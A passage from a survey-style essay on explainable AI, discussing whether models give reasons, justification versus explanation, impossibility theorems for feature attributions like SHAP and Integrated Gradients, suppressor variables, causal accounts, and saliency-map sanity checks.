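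They prefer reason explanations because these state the role that each fact played. In a more complicated version, April got into Yale after her mother bribed the school. The system might count the bribe as a reason against hiring her, or it might only stop counting the Yale degree in her favour. A counterfactual explanation, such as "without the bribe, the system would have recommended her", is true in both cases. Herbert might agree with one use of the fact and reject the other, so he needs to know how the system used it. The applicant who faced the AND lender and the OR lender had a similar problem, because the same scores were compatible with different roles for the debt.

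Baum and colleagues use "motivating reasons" in a functional sense, for "information which plays a certain role in determining the output", so a model does not need awareness to have them. They accept that a network may contain no reasoning process, or one that people cannot access or understand. They then suggest building a simpler system that gives much the same recommendations for similar inputs, and attributing reasons to the simpler system. They see LIME as a starting point. If it highlights a giraffe's neck, a person can extract "the animal has a long neck" as a reason.

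This last step weakens the argument from responsibility. Suppose the hiring system relies on race, while the simpler system reproduces its recommendations for similar applicants by relying on hobbies. Herbert would learn a reason that played no part in the recommendation, and would still not know that he was discriminating. Baum and colleagues themselves require a reason explanation to cite only information that contributed to the output, which a simpler system cannot guarantee merely by giving similar answers.

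### Simplified explanations and the truth

In *Explaining machine learning decisions* (2022), Zerilli thinks that people often do not need an explanation that follows the network's computation. He draws on Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Someone playing against a chess computer does better to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules than to study its circuits. Zerilli thinks that something in machines can play the part that beliefs play when we interpret people, though he does not claim that machines literally have beliefs.

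He argues that a brief explanation that makes the system's behaviour predictable is often enough for assessing whether a decision was justified. When a council bans tall buildings, residents want to know the two or three considerations that persuaded most of its members, and scans of the members' brains would not help them. A machine that takes over an official's role should generally meet the same standard, especially since the human brain is also too complex for anyone to follow.

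One of his examples is a neural network that takes 80 facts about a prisoner and classifies the risk of reoffending. Suppose it had learned to give a high score to anyone over 21 whose offence rated above 8 out of 10. People could predict many of its scores from this rule without knowing anything about its layers. If they found instead that it linked Hispanic heritage to criminality, that finding alone would be enough to contest a score. He also cites an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Snow is not a property of wolves, so an explanation that cites the snow shows that the classification was unjustified.

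Zerilli recognises exceptions. A short list of features misleads if many features matter equally, and engineers need to know much more about a system to repair it. Sometimes people know what a system relied on but not how to interpret it. One medical model associated asthma with recovery from pneumonia, probably because hospitals treat asthmatic patients more aggressively. A doctor who knew only that the model counted asthma in a patient's favour could not judge its recommendation.

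But his standard for prediction is too loose. He asks for accuracy significantly better than chance and no worse than people's explanations of their own decisions provide. Suppose both lenders from the earlier example tell the applicant, who has high debt and a short credit history, "We refused you because of your high debt." The applicant takes this to mean that each lender refuses people with high debt and accepts everyone else.

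| Kind of applicant | Predicted from the explanation | AND lender | OR lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| High debt only | Refuse | Accept | Refuse |
| Short history only | Accept | Accept | Refuse |
| Both problems | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The prediction is right for three of the four kinds of applicant with each lender. If the four kinds are equally common, that is 75%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. But the OR lender's explanation gives the wrong prediction for people whose only problem is a short history, and the applicant will be one of them after paying off the debt. The explanation "we refuse anyone with high debt or a short history" would correct this and is still brief. Those who set the standard need to specify which predictions an explanation must get right.

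Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), asks whether a simplification can count as an explanation. On the traditional view in the philosophy of science, an explanation must be true. The theory that heat is a fluid called caloric made sense of many observations but did not explain them, because there is no such fluid. Páez argues that people lack the access to black-box models that they would need to give a true explanation of a particular decision, partly because training involves randomness. The point about randomness does not seem decisive, because randomness during training does not prevent people from finding out how the finished model works.

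He proposes that researchers should aim for understanding instead, since understanding may not require every statement to be true. Scientists learn a lot from idealised models that are strictly false, which the philosopher Catherine Elgin calls "felicitous falsehoods". A simplified model of a network could help people in the same way. But a physicist who ignores friction usually knows when it matters, while a loan officer who sees LIME's weights usually doesn't know where they stop being a good guide to the model, so the simplification is more likely to mislead the officer. Someone would have to supply that information along with the weights.

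### Graff's case against reason explanations

In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) argues that both Zerilli and Baum et al. are wrong to hold that explainable AI provides such explanations. He divides theories of reason explanations into two main families and argues that neither applies to black-box models.

Theories in the first family hold that a reason explanation is true because of states in the decision-maker that cause the decision or dispose them to make it. These states must include a normative attitude, such as the loan officer's view that heavy debt counts against lending. Graff finds it unclear how the causal or dispositional states of a black-box model could amount to such an attitude. In the loan example, a higher debt ratio raises the output, but this does not show that the model regards debt as a ground for anything.

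In the second family of theories, which Graff calls interpretative, a reason explanation shows a decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's point of view. Whoever gives the explanation must therefore be able to answer further normative questions accurately. If someone asks why debt matters, the officer can reply that people with heavy payments miss instalments and that the bank wants its money back. These answers make sense because the officer has concerns and beliefs that other people recognise. According to Graff, black-box models and the methods for explaining them do not meet these conditions. Somebody could invent such answers for the loan model, but would have no grounds for thinking them accurate.

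He concludes that people should regard the results of explanation methods as something other than reasons, such as causal explanations. Calling them reasons may create false expectations and lead users to rely on the models too much. Logins (2025), in *Explainable AI and the philosophy of reasons*, proposes the opposite, that post-hoc methods might improve if researchers moved from causal explanation to explanation by reasons.

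Graff's opponents can reject the conditions his argument depends on. Baum and colleagues adopt something like a dispositional view but do not require a normative attitude. Zerilli's view is interpretative, but he requires only brevity and prediction. The dispute is therefore partly about how much the word "reason" should imply. On Dennett's account, one can attribute beliefs and desires even to a thermostat. If attributing reasons requires no more than that, saying that a model has them adds little to saying which inputs affected its output and how.

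This suggests that Baum and colleagues could accept Graff's conclusion without giving up much. Herbert needs to know which facts affected the recommendation, in which direction and how strongly, and whether one fact cancelled the effect of another. A sufficiently detailed causal explanation can provide this information. He can then decide for himself which of those facts are good reasons, but he can't treat the system as a colleague who has already considered that question.

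Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue the opposite in *The Reasons of AI Systems*, claiming that it can be fitting to explain AI outputs by the systems' own practical reasons. Their argument starts from the premise that people use these systems because they work so well. The 2022 paper suggests how this premise might support the conclusion, since it describes a well-working system as one that reliably responds to normative reasons across many situations. But a painkiller also works well, and nobody thinks it has reasons, so the argument has to show that the way AI systems succeed calls for a different kind of explanation. It also offers little help with biased or broken systems, where people most need an explanation.

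Whether a model has reasons to give may also depend on what kind of system it is. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defends treating some AI systems as intentional agents. It argues that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, and that describing a system as choosing between alternatives suits such questions. In some planning software, one can identify the goal with a desire and the software's model of its surroundings with beliefs. Graff's demand for recognisable concerns and beliefs seems easier to meet in such software than in a model that only turns loan applications into risk scores.

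Experiments can test some implications of such claims. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) presents a method that assigns each neuron a "reason vector", and reports that intervening on a neuron according to its vector changes the output as expected. This result supports a claim about what the neuron does in the network, but does not address Graff's objection that having such an effect is different from taking something to be a reason.

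In his dissertation, *Decision-makers without Reasons* (2026), Graff reaches a more sweeping conclusion about moral reasons. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein, he argues that current and foreseeable AI systems do not have moral reasons because they do not share the human "form of life". According to Utrecht University's summary, *PhD defence Joris Graff*, people can make moral choices because they belong to a community whose members learn from one another and hold one another responsible. Graff also develops a formal model of moral reasoning, in which reasons are premises of rules that allow exceptions and carry numerical weights. He takes the basic idea from the philosopher John Horty, whose work Baum and colleagues also recommend for representing reasons. Graff and Baum and colleagues therefore agree that software can usefully represent reasons, although they disagree about whether it can have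 any.

### People who keep to the reasons they state

Zerilli sees no basis for thinking that a model's "reasons" are a worse guide to its behaviour than people's reasons are to theirs. Psychologists have found that people can be wrong about why they made a decision. In an experiment by Johansson and colleagues, participants chose which of two faces they found more attractive. The experimenters then secretly swapped the pictures and asked participants to explain their choice. Most did not notice the swap and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

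Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, accepts this evidence but thinks it leaves out that people who state a reason often commit themselves to it and then try to think and act accordingly. A loan officer who tells an applicant that their debt was too high will feel some pressure to approve a similar applicant with little debt, or to explain a refusal. The explanation makes the officer more predictable even if it was partly wrong about the original decision. LIME's explanations have no such effect on the model they describe. People may still expect one because they are used to receiving reasons from other people.

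Peters claims only that people are sometimes more transparent or trustworthy than AI systems. His point matters most to an applicant who wants to reapply, because a reason the officer adopts afterwards can guide later decisions, even though it cannot make the first explanation true. A lender could also make this commitment, for instance by promising to reconsider anyone who fixes the problem named in a refusal, but the applicant would then be relying on the lender's promise rather than on the model.

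Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, argues that explanation methods can provide public reasons in support of an opaque system's outputs in science, where some uncertainty is unavoidable even when people do all the work. This is consistent with his earlier argument, because a reason can support a conclusion without binding the system that produced the conclusion.

Language models that deliberate in words may seem to answer both Peters and Graff. SHAP scores are computed after the output and cannot affect it, but the considerations a language model writes before its answer become input for the words that follow, so they can influence the answer. The model can also respond to further questions about why a consideration matters, which a list of scores cannot do.

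In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad applies a stricter test, based on the work of the philosopher Robert Brandom. In this view, giving a reason means taking on commitments. A speaker who makes incompatible claims loses the right to some of them and has to repair or withdraw what they said. Muhammad examines one short answer from Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and asks whether the model is giving reasons in this sense or only producing text that looks like reasons.

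Within a single conversation, a language model can come close to passing this test, because a user can point out a contradiction and the model can revise its answer. But unless the operator stores what the model said, its commitments do not carry over to the next conversation, so a second applicant could not hold it to what it told the first. Graff also requires the answers to be accurate, and only tests of such self-explanations can show how often they are. Zerilli's assurance that models are too simple to have deceptive motives was about networks trained to classify cases, and extending it to language models would be rash. So deliberation in words weakens the argument that a model has no way of giving reasons, but does not establish that the reasons it gives are its own.

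### Whether people need the model's reasons

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, agree with Graff that post-hoc methods do not deliver a model's motivating reasons. In their view, an effective explanation needs motivating reasons, while a justification needs only normative reasons, which are the most that post-hoc methods can supply. In their example, a lender refuses Steve a loan, and LIME explains the decision with a linear model whose weights would be different for another applicant, Stacey. They call Steve's weights a rationalization, because a straight line can touch a curve at one point but cannot follow it everywhere. This criticism is fair if the lender presents Steve's weights as its general lending policy, but too strong if LIME is used only to describe the model near Steve's case, since a line that touches a curve does show its slope at that point.

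They propose asking instead whether using a model is justifiable, for example because it distributes expected benefits and harms in an ethically acceptable way. Doctors and patients trust paracetamol although nobody fully understands how it works, because they trust the institutions that test medicines. Understanding does not guarantee trust either. The authors imagine a transparent system for allocating donor organs that is fair except that it lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. People who understood this system would trust it less. But the example also supports the case for explanation, because people could withdraw their trust only after learning about the cars, and they might never learn about them if the system were opaque.

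Babic and colleagues also compare justification with an appeal in an American court. The appeal judge checks whether the stated reasons are sound and whether the trial court made legal errors, without investigating the trial judge's true motives. This comparison works only if someone has stated reasons for the particular decision. A justification for using the hiring system in general would not tell April why the company rejected her. The system might be the fairest available and still have wronged her, and this possibility led Baum and colleagues to insist on a responsible person.

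Others argue that reliability is enough. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, describes their position before criticising it. The philosopher Alex London argues that medicine has long used treatments that work for unknown reasons, and that preferring an explainable system to a more accurate one can leave diseases undiagnosed. Durán and Jongsma hold that doctors may trust the dose of chemotherapy an AI system recommends if the system is reliable. They judge reliability by expert knowledge as well as test results, so they would reject a system that predicts criminality from faces even if it scored well. Rejecting it requires knowing what the system uses as input, so even this position requires some information about how a system works.

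The reliability view can also be defended against worries about discrimination. Maya Krishnan argues that people can detect bias by comparing outcomes between groups and can correct it without explaining the model. This is a good method for a regulator with enough data. Baum and colleagues reply in effect that a bias may not appear in the overall figures, and that developers often lack the data on protected characteristics that the comparison requires. Herbert could not learn from even an accurate comparison whether the system was wrong about April.

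Buijsman challenges the reliability view on its own terms, by looking at the quality of final decisions. In high-risk settings, a person usually decides what to do with the model's output. Experiments show that people often rely on accurate systems too little or too much, so a better model does not guarantee better decisions. Institutions also use explanations to find out what went wrong and improve their procedures. Buijsman also reviews the case that people need explanations to speak up for themselves, exercise their autonomy and share in decisions about their own treatment. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, are more sceptical. They accept that explanations are sometimes important but think that a general right to them is often unnecessary, impossible to fulfil or badly targeted.

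Buijsman admits that current explanation methods usually fall short of these goals. He proposes requiring that people be able to explain the decision, even if nobody can explain the model. He thinks institutions should avoid systems that do most of the deciding and leave a person to check the output, and should use opaque AI in a supporting role. A lender might use it to find missing documents or show the loan officer similar past cases. The officer would then decide based on income and debt, and could explain a refusal without mentioning the model.

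Philosophical argument can show that a list of scores does not contain a normative reason, and that signing a decision does not by itself make a person responsible for everything it involves. It cannot show whether a particular model's scores are faithful, or whether Buijsman's arrangement would lead to better loans than an accurate model working alone. His proposal also depends on whether officers can tell what influenced their decisions. An officer who has seen an opaque model's selection of past cases may be influenced by it and still sincerely cite only the applicant's debt, just as the participants in Johansson's experiment sincerely justified choices they had not made. The lender could check for this by having officers decide some of the same applications without the model and comparing the results.

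## What mathematical proofs show about feature attributions

The AND lender and the OR lender refused the same applicant under different rules but gave the same SHAP scores. That example was constructed, but several proofs show how general the problem is. They establish what people can and cannot infer from a list of scores when they know little else about the model.

### Equal scores for opposite behaviour

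*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies questions such as whether a model's output would rise or fall if a feature increased slightly, which an applicant would want to know before reapplying. Its theorem covers every attribution method with two properties.

A method is **complete** if its scores for a case add up to the difference between the model's output for that case and its average output over some set of comparison cases, called the baseline. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. A method is **linear** if, when a model adds up separate functions of single features, the method gives each feature the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a 2017 method that adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input, such as an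 all-black image, to the actual input.

Suppose a lender's model uses only the debt ratio, and the baseline consists of five equally common kinds of applicant. An applicant with a debt ratio of 30% wants an explanation. Here are three models the lender might have.

| Debt ratio | Risk, model A | Risk, model B | Risk, model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
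| 30% (the applicant) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 40% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Score for debt ratio | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 |

With a single feature, completeness alone determines the score, which must equal the applicant's predicted risk minus the average. The score is therefore the same in models A and B, although slightly more debt would raise this applicant's predicted risk in A and lower it in B. Models A and C give the same predictions for everyone with a debt ratio between 20% and 40%, but their scores for this applicant have opposite signs because the average also depends on applicants outside that range.

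Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this always happens. For any behaviour near the applicant and any number, some model has that behaviour and receives that number as its score. Linearity extends the result to models with many features, because if a model ignores all features but one, that feature gets the score it would have had alone.

To compare attribution with guessing, they treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. The user has a rule that turns a score into a verdict, "rising" or "falling", possibly with some randomness. Let *h* be the probability that the rule returns "falling" when the score is +0.10. The rule cannot distinguish A from B, so it is right about A with probability 1 − *h* and right about B with probability *h*. The two probabilities add up to 1 for any rule, including tossing a coin or always answering "rising". The specificity of a rule is its chance of being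 right about the worst model of the first kind (here, rising), and its sensitivity is its chance of being right about the worst model of the second kind (falling). The theorem is

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

and guessing already achieves equality. So a positive score does not imply that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero does not imply that the feature makes no difference. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on survival. The theorem does not show that they were mistaken, only that their scores did not entitle them to the conclusion.

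The theorem applies only if some of the baseline cases lie outside the range of feature values that the user is asking about. The possible models must also be varied enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it, as neural networks of reasonable size can. And the user must have no information about the model except the attribution. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, because their slope is the same everywhere. If the user asks only about an infinitesimally small change, the plain gradient gives a reliable answer, though SHAP and Integrated Gradients still don't. The theorem also doesn't change the fact that SHAP's formula shows how Shapley's rule divides the gap between this output and the average.

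### Running the model again

Anyone who can run the lender's model at debt ratios of 20% and 40% can see at once which way the risk moves. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this simple approach works for a related question, whether the model reacts to a feature at all. Suppose the output can change at most *L* times as fast as the feature, and the user wants to know whether some change in the feature of up to δ would move the output by at least ε. The user tries *n* random values in that range. If the model is that sensitive, the user finds out with probability

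$$1-\Bigl(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^{n}$$

and if the model does not react at all, the user never gets a false alarm. With *L* = 1, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% change in the output, the fraction is 0.4, so five queries give a 92% chance of detection. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 queries for a chance above 90%.

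SHAP software also runs the model many times, but it averages the results, which removes the information the applicant wanted, as in the example of the two lenders. Direct queries succeed because someone has decided beforehand exactly what to find out. They require access to the model, which a lender has but an applicant usually doesn't.

### Why useful advice sometimes has to jump

Applicants might also expect advice to be stable. If two people differ by a few pounds of income, it seems wrong to give them opposite advice. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2023) proves that no attribution method can always be stable in this way and also always be useful for changing a decision.

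Attribution scores can be treated as a direction in which to change the input. A method is **recourse sensitive** if its scores point towards a change that is within the user's reach and achieves what the user wants, whenever such a change exists. It is **robust** if it is continuous, meaning that the scores never jump when the input changes very slightly. For a wide range of things that users might want, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties.

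A model with one feature is enough to show the idea of the proof. Let the model's output be *x*², and suppose that users want to raise it by at least 1 and can move *x* by at most 2. A user at *x* = 1 has to move right, because moving left by 2 leads to −1, where the output is the same as before. A user at *x* = −1 has to move left. Anyone between −0.75 and 0.75 can succeed by moving in either direction. A recourse-sensitive method must therefore give a positive score at 1 and a negative score at −1. If the score changes continuously, it passes through zero somewhere between −0.75 and 0.75, and a user at that point gets no direction, even though either one would work.

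Van Erven's failed attempts to get a transport card from the Dutch railways inspired a more practical example. An automatic check accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For one rejected picture, LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods all produced a flat attribution map. Following these maps would not have changed the result, although darkening the background would have been enough to get the picture accepted.

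Unlike Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, this one applies to every attribution method and to counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual that finds the nearest acceptable input is always useful in the required sense, so it must sometimes be unstable. If the refused applicants fill a disc, for example, two applicants just either side of the centre will be directed opposite ways, because each is closest to the edge on their own side. The problem disappears when the accepted inputs form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two accepted inputs contains only accepted inputs. The nearest accepted input is then unique and shifts smoothly as the applicant's input changes. But few realistic models are so simple, and Fokkema and colleagues expect the problem even in a linear model with one squared feature added.

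They would give up stability before usefulness, which seems right for loan applicants. They also suggest giving the user several options instead of one. A user in the middle of the *x*² example would then learn about both directions, and neighbouring users would get largely overlapping lists. The theorem is therefore less discouraging than it sounds, because it mostly rules out giving one piece of advice where there should be two.

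### Irrelevant features with high scores

In *Explainability is Not a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang test SHAP against a logical definition of feature relevance. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing those features at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. A feature is **relevant** if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed, and **irrelevant** otherwise.

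In their example, a college uses a model to predict how many extra-curricular activities each student will take up. The model predicts one activity for every honours student. For other students, it predicts four if they study arts and come from outside a city, seven if they study arts and come from a city, and none if they study anything else. For an honours student from a city who studies science, the model predicts one activity, and only her honours status is relevant to that prediction. But if all twelve kinds of student are equally common, her SHAP scores are 0 for honours status, +0.083 for coming from a city and −0.5 for studying science.

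The score is zero because rises and falls in the expected number cancel when averaged over all the orders in which the features can be learned. The average prediction is 1.42, so learning first that she is an honours student lowers the expected number to 1. If we already know that she studies science, the expected number is 0.5, and learning that she is an honours student raises it to 1. If the model predicted two and three activities for the arts students instead of four and seven, honours status would get the highest score, 0.28, even though the model would treat honours students exactly as before.

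This example is weaker than it looks because it depends on treating the prediction as an amount. If the output is instead 1 when the model predicts exactly one activity and 0 otherwise, honours status gets a score of 0.5 and the other two features get 0, as they should on logical grounds.

Recoding does not help with models whose output is already yes or no, and for some of these, Shapley values rank features just as strangely. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of yes-or-no features from four upwards, there are functions for which an irrelevant feature gets the largest score, ignoring signs. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) examined previously published decision trees. In a tree for diagnosing meningitis, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 151 of the 768 possible patients, or 19.7%.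 In a tree that separates ripe fruit from unripe, the same happened in 16.8% of the possible cases. In five classifiers they built from public datasets, it happened in 11.5% to 33.3% of the cases they tested.

Defenders of SHAP can reply by pointing to one of the meningitis patients, who was over five years old, lived in a rural area, was not vomiting and had no petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin). Age together with either the rural area or the absence of vomiting was sufficient for the diagnosis, so petechiae were irrelevant. Their absence nevertheless scored −0.143, about three times the size of the 0.045 that the rural area and the absence of vomiting each received. But in this tree, petechiae alone guarantee the diagnosis, so learning that the patient had none made it less likely, and the negative score is correct in that sense. A doctor might well want to know that the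 tree reached its diagnosis despite the absence of an important sign.

Huang and Marques-Silva discuss the objection that SHAP and logical relevance measure different things. They answer that they cannot see what a score could mean if a decisive feature can get zero and a useless one can get the largest score. The meningitis example suggests that the score means an average change in expectation, although the critics are right that few people would call this "importance".

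Other critics pointed out that there are several versions of Shapley values, some of which compare the case with a fixed baseline. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that baselines made the results worse in their first experiments. Critics also complained that the examples are artificial, and they reply that a single counterexample is enough to show that a theory is unsound. Whether their examples are counterexamples depends on what the theory claims. They quote earlier researchers who promised that a feature with "no influence" on a prediction would get a score of zero. The axiom behind this promise covers only features that never change the output for anyone, and in the college model the field of study does change it for students without honours. The examples therefore refute a natural reading of the axiom but not the axiom itself.

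The critics still use Shapley's rule. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) propose a new definition of SHAP scores that they say removes the flaws. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) still call the use of the usual definition a prime example of a provable lack of rigour.

### From possible cases to typical ones

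A proof that a method fails on some model does not show how likely the method is to fail on a lender's own model. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is about specificity and sensitivity on the worst model of each kind, and training does not search for the worst model. If trained models usually behave simply near most applicants, a positive SHAP score might usually go with a rising output, even though the theorem is true.

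Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages. They took a family of simple curves, *ax*ⁿ − *x*, and drew *a* at random from a normal distribution. At *x* = 1, for a range of baselines, any complete and linear method gives a score with the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight public datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. For 20 examples per dataset, they used the scores to predict whether raising or lowering a feature by up to 10% of its range would give the higher output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Simple gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the images.

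So the poor results also occur with models that nobody designed to cause trouble. The experiments were still narrow, because the networks for tabular data were small, the changes were slight, and the rule for reading the scores used only their sign and size. The experiments give no reason to doubt that attributions can help developers find faults, as with the classifier that relied on "Posting".

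Huang and Marques-Silva calculated their percentages over 768 patients, one for each possible combination of symptoms and circumstances. Some combinations are far more common than others among real patients, so the share of real patients with a misleading ranking could be much higher or lower than 19.7%.

Proofs about computing time raise the same issue. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) acknowledges results showing that, for most non-trivial models, it is computationally intractable to produce explanations that are both interpretable and faithful to the model's predictions. These results usually describe how the computing time for the hardest cases grows with the size of the problem. They do not rule out checking every combination of features when a lender's model uses only four.

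The proofs change who has to provide evidence. A lender that tells an applicant to pay off debt needs to check that advice on its own model first.

### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Even a perfectly faithful score can lead people to a false conclusion if they take it to be about the world. Suppose a model has to predict a quantity *z*, and there is also a disturbance *d* that has nothing to do with *z*. The model receives two features:

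$$x_1=z+d,\qquad x_2=d$$

The model *x*₁ − *x*₂ is perfect, because (*z* + *d*) − *d* = *z*. It gives *x*₂ a weight of −1, the same size as the weight of *x*₁, although *x*₂ is independent of the target and so cannot predict it on its own. Variables like *x*₂ are called suppressor variables, and they also make regression coefficients harder to interpret.

*Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) uses the same example with the sign of *x*₂ reversed. It also gives a medical case in which a disease affects blood pressure and is equally common at all ages, but blood pressure also rises with age. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a patient's blood pressure is 25 units above average and age accounts for 20 of them. The model subtracts the effect of age and returns 5. If SHAP treats the two features as independent and compares the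 patient with the average, it attributes +25 to blood pressure and −20 to age.

A doctor who sees −20 next to age might wrongly conclude that old age protects people from the disease. The score is still faithful, because the model does subtract 20 for age. Accounting for the dependence between the features reduces the scores but doesn't remove the problem. If the two parts of blood pressure are normally distributed and have equal variance, SHAP then gives blood pressure +8.75 and age −3.75.

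Running the model again on a changed input does not settle the matter either. Raising the age feature by 10 while holding blood pressure fixed lowers the output from 5 to −5. But if the same patient grew older, both features would rise by 10 and the output would stay at 5. The changed input describes a different, older person with the same blood pressure and less sign of disease.

According to Haufe and colleagues, theoretical work has shown that SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients, simple gradients and counterfactual explanations all give importance to suppressors. Ribeiro and colleagues had imagined a doctor comparing highlighted symptoms with medical knowledge. Haufe and colleagues see a problem with this, because a doctor who knows that age has no connection with the disease might reject an excellent model for "using" it. A regulator could make a similar mistake, because a large score for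 a protected characteristic may mean either that the model discriminates or that it is correcting another feature for that characteristic's influence, and the score does not distinguish the two.

Haufe and colleagues also criticise the most common tests of faithfulness, in which researchers remove a feature and measure how much worse the predictions become. Removing *x*₂ makes them worse, so a method that credits *x*₂ passes. This criticism seems too severe if the aim is to describe the model, which does depend on *x*₂. It is justified when people treat a pass as evidence that a feature is related to the disease.

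Replacing the model with a simpler one would not help, since *x*₁ − *x*₂ is already about as simple as a model can be. The model's users need to know how the features depend on each other and on the target. Haufe and colleagues note that many usual interpretations are correct when the features are independent. Some methods reject suppressors in simple linear cases, but they either cannot be applied to non-linear models or perform worse on non-linear data.

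Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that better models and better explanations cannot close this gap. Scientists often train a model on some phenomenon, explain the model, and present the explanation as a discovery about the phenomenon. They check that the model is reliable by comparing its predictions with what happened, and that the explanation is faithful by comparing it with the model. Neither check shows whether the process the model uses to make its predictions matches the process that produces the phenomenon.

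The main example is a study that trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Heatmaps showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of the image. The researchers confirmed this by swapping markers between positive and negative images, which changed the networks' output far more than swapping random patches did. The markers predicted the diagnosis only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks' performance fell by about half at new hospitals. The heatmaps were faithful, but they displayed the markers in the same way as cloudy areas in the lungs. People could tell the two apart only because they already knew something about X-rays and lungs.

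Testing at new hospitals exposed the markers, but Oh and Jin then consider a false clue that holds everywhere. For instance, sick patients might always lie on the table in a different position from healthy ones. A model that recognised the position would then make the same predictions as a model that recognised the disease on every image anyone could collect. To separate the two, a researcher would have to deliberately place a sick patient in the healthy position, which requires some idea beforehand of what counts as the disease and what counts as the position.

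Even a model that predicted every possible case correctly could work differently from the phenomenon, because different mechanisms can produce the same results. Oh and Jin conclude that explanations of reliable models can suggest hypotheses, but that support for a hypothesis has to come from theory or from experiments on the phenomenon. Their argument applies to a loan officer who looks at the debt ratio's +0.25 and tells the applicant that debt makes people default. It does not count against a faithful answer to the applicant who asks why the model gave a score of 0.62, because that question is about the model.

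In *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, Karimi (2026) proposes a single standard for both kinds of question, the causal model of whatever the question is about. In Karimi's view, this model is the correct standard that researchers often complain they lack for checking their methods. A causal model consists of a set of variables, an equation that gives each variable in terms of its direct causes, and a probability distribution for outside influences. In the blood pressure case, its diagram would have arrows from the disease and from age to blood pressure, but none between age and the disease. Anyone with that diagram could see that the −20 is a correction.

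Karimi sorts questions into those about the data, the model and a single decision. For example, "Why are most successful applicants male?" is about the world that produced the data, and "How can I change my loan rejection?" is about a decision. Two theorems show that access to the true causal model is enough to answer all of these questions correctly, and that anyone whose causal model differs from the true one will get at least one of them wrong.

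These theorems prove less than they seem to. Karimi defines a correct answer as the one given by the true causal model, and assumes that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of the questions. The second theorem is then little more than a restatement of that assumption. Karimi defends it as an ideal to aim at, like the best possible classifier in statistics, which researchers approximate but never have. The ideal is useful because people who aim at it have to state which system they are asking about. The theorems refer to one true causal model, but answering the questions requires at least two, one for the world and one for the trained network.

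The causal structure of the world and that of a trained network are not equally hard to find. Researchers who try to learn the causes of a disease or of loan defaults from data have to worry about hidden common causes. They may also need amounts of data that grow exponentially with the number of variables, and several causal diagrams often fit the same data equally well. Karimi accepts that simpler explanations based on correlation may be enough for someone who only wants to spot patterns or anomalies. With a trained network, researchers have all the equations and can change any part of it and observe the effect. The difficulty is grouping billions of small steps into causes that a person can understand.

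## Tests on models, and disagreement over how to measure faithfulness

Researchers can alter a trained network however they like, so they can create cases where they know beforehand roughly what a faithful explanation would look like. The best-known early tests required only that explanations of a network's outputs change when someone destroys what the network has learned.

### Sanity checks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied this idea to heatmap methods for image networks with two tests. In the weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end down, and compared each new heatmap with the original. In the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better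 than guessing on new pictures. If its heatmaps look like those of a network trained on the true labels, they can't contain much information about how pictures relate to those labels.

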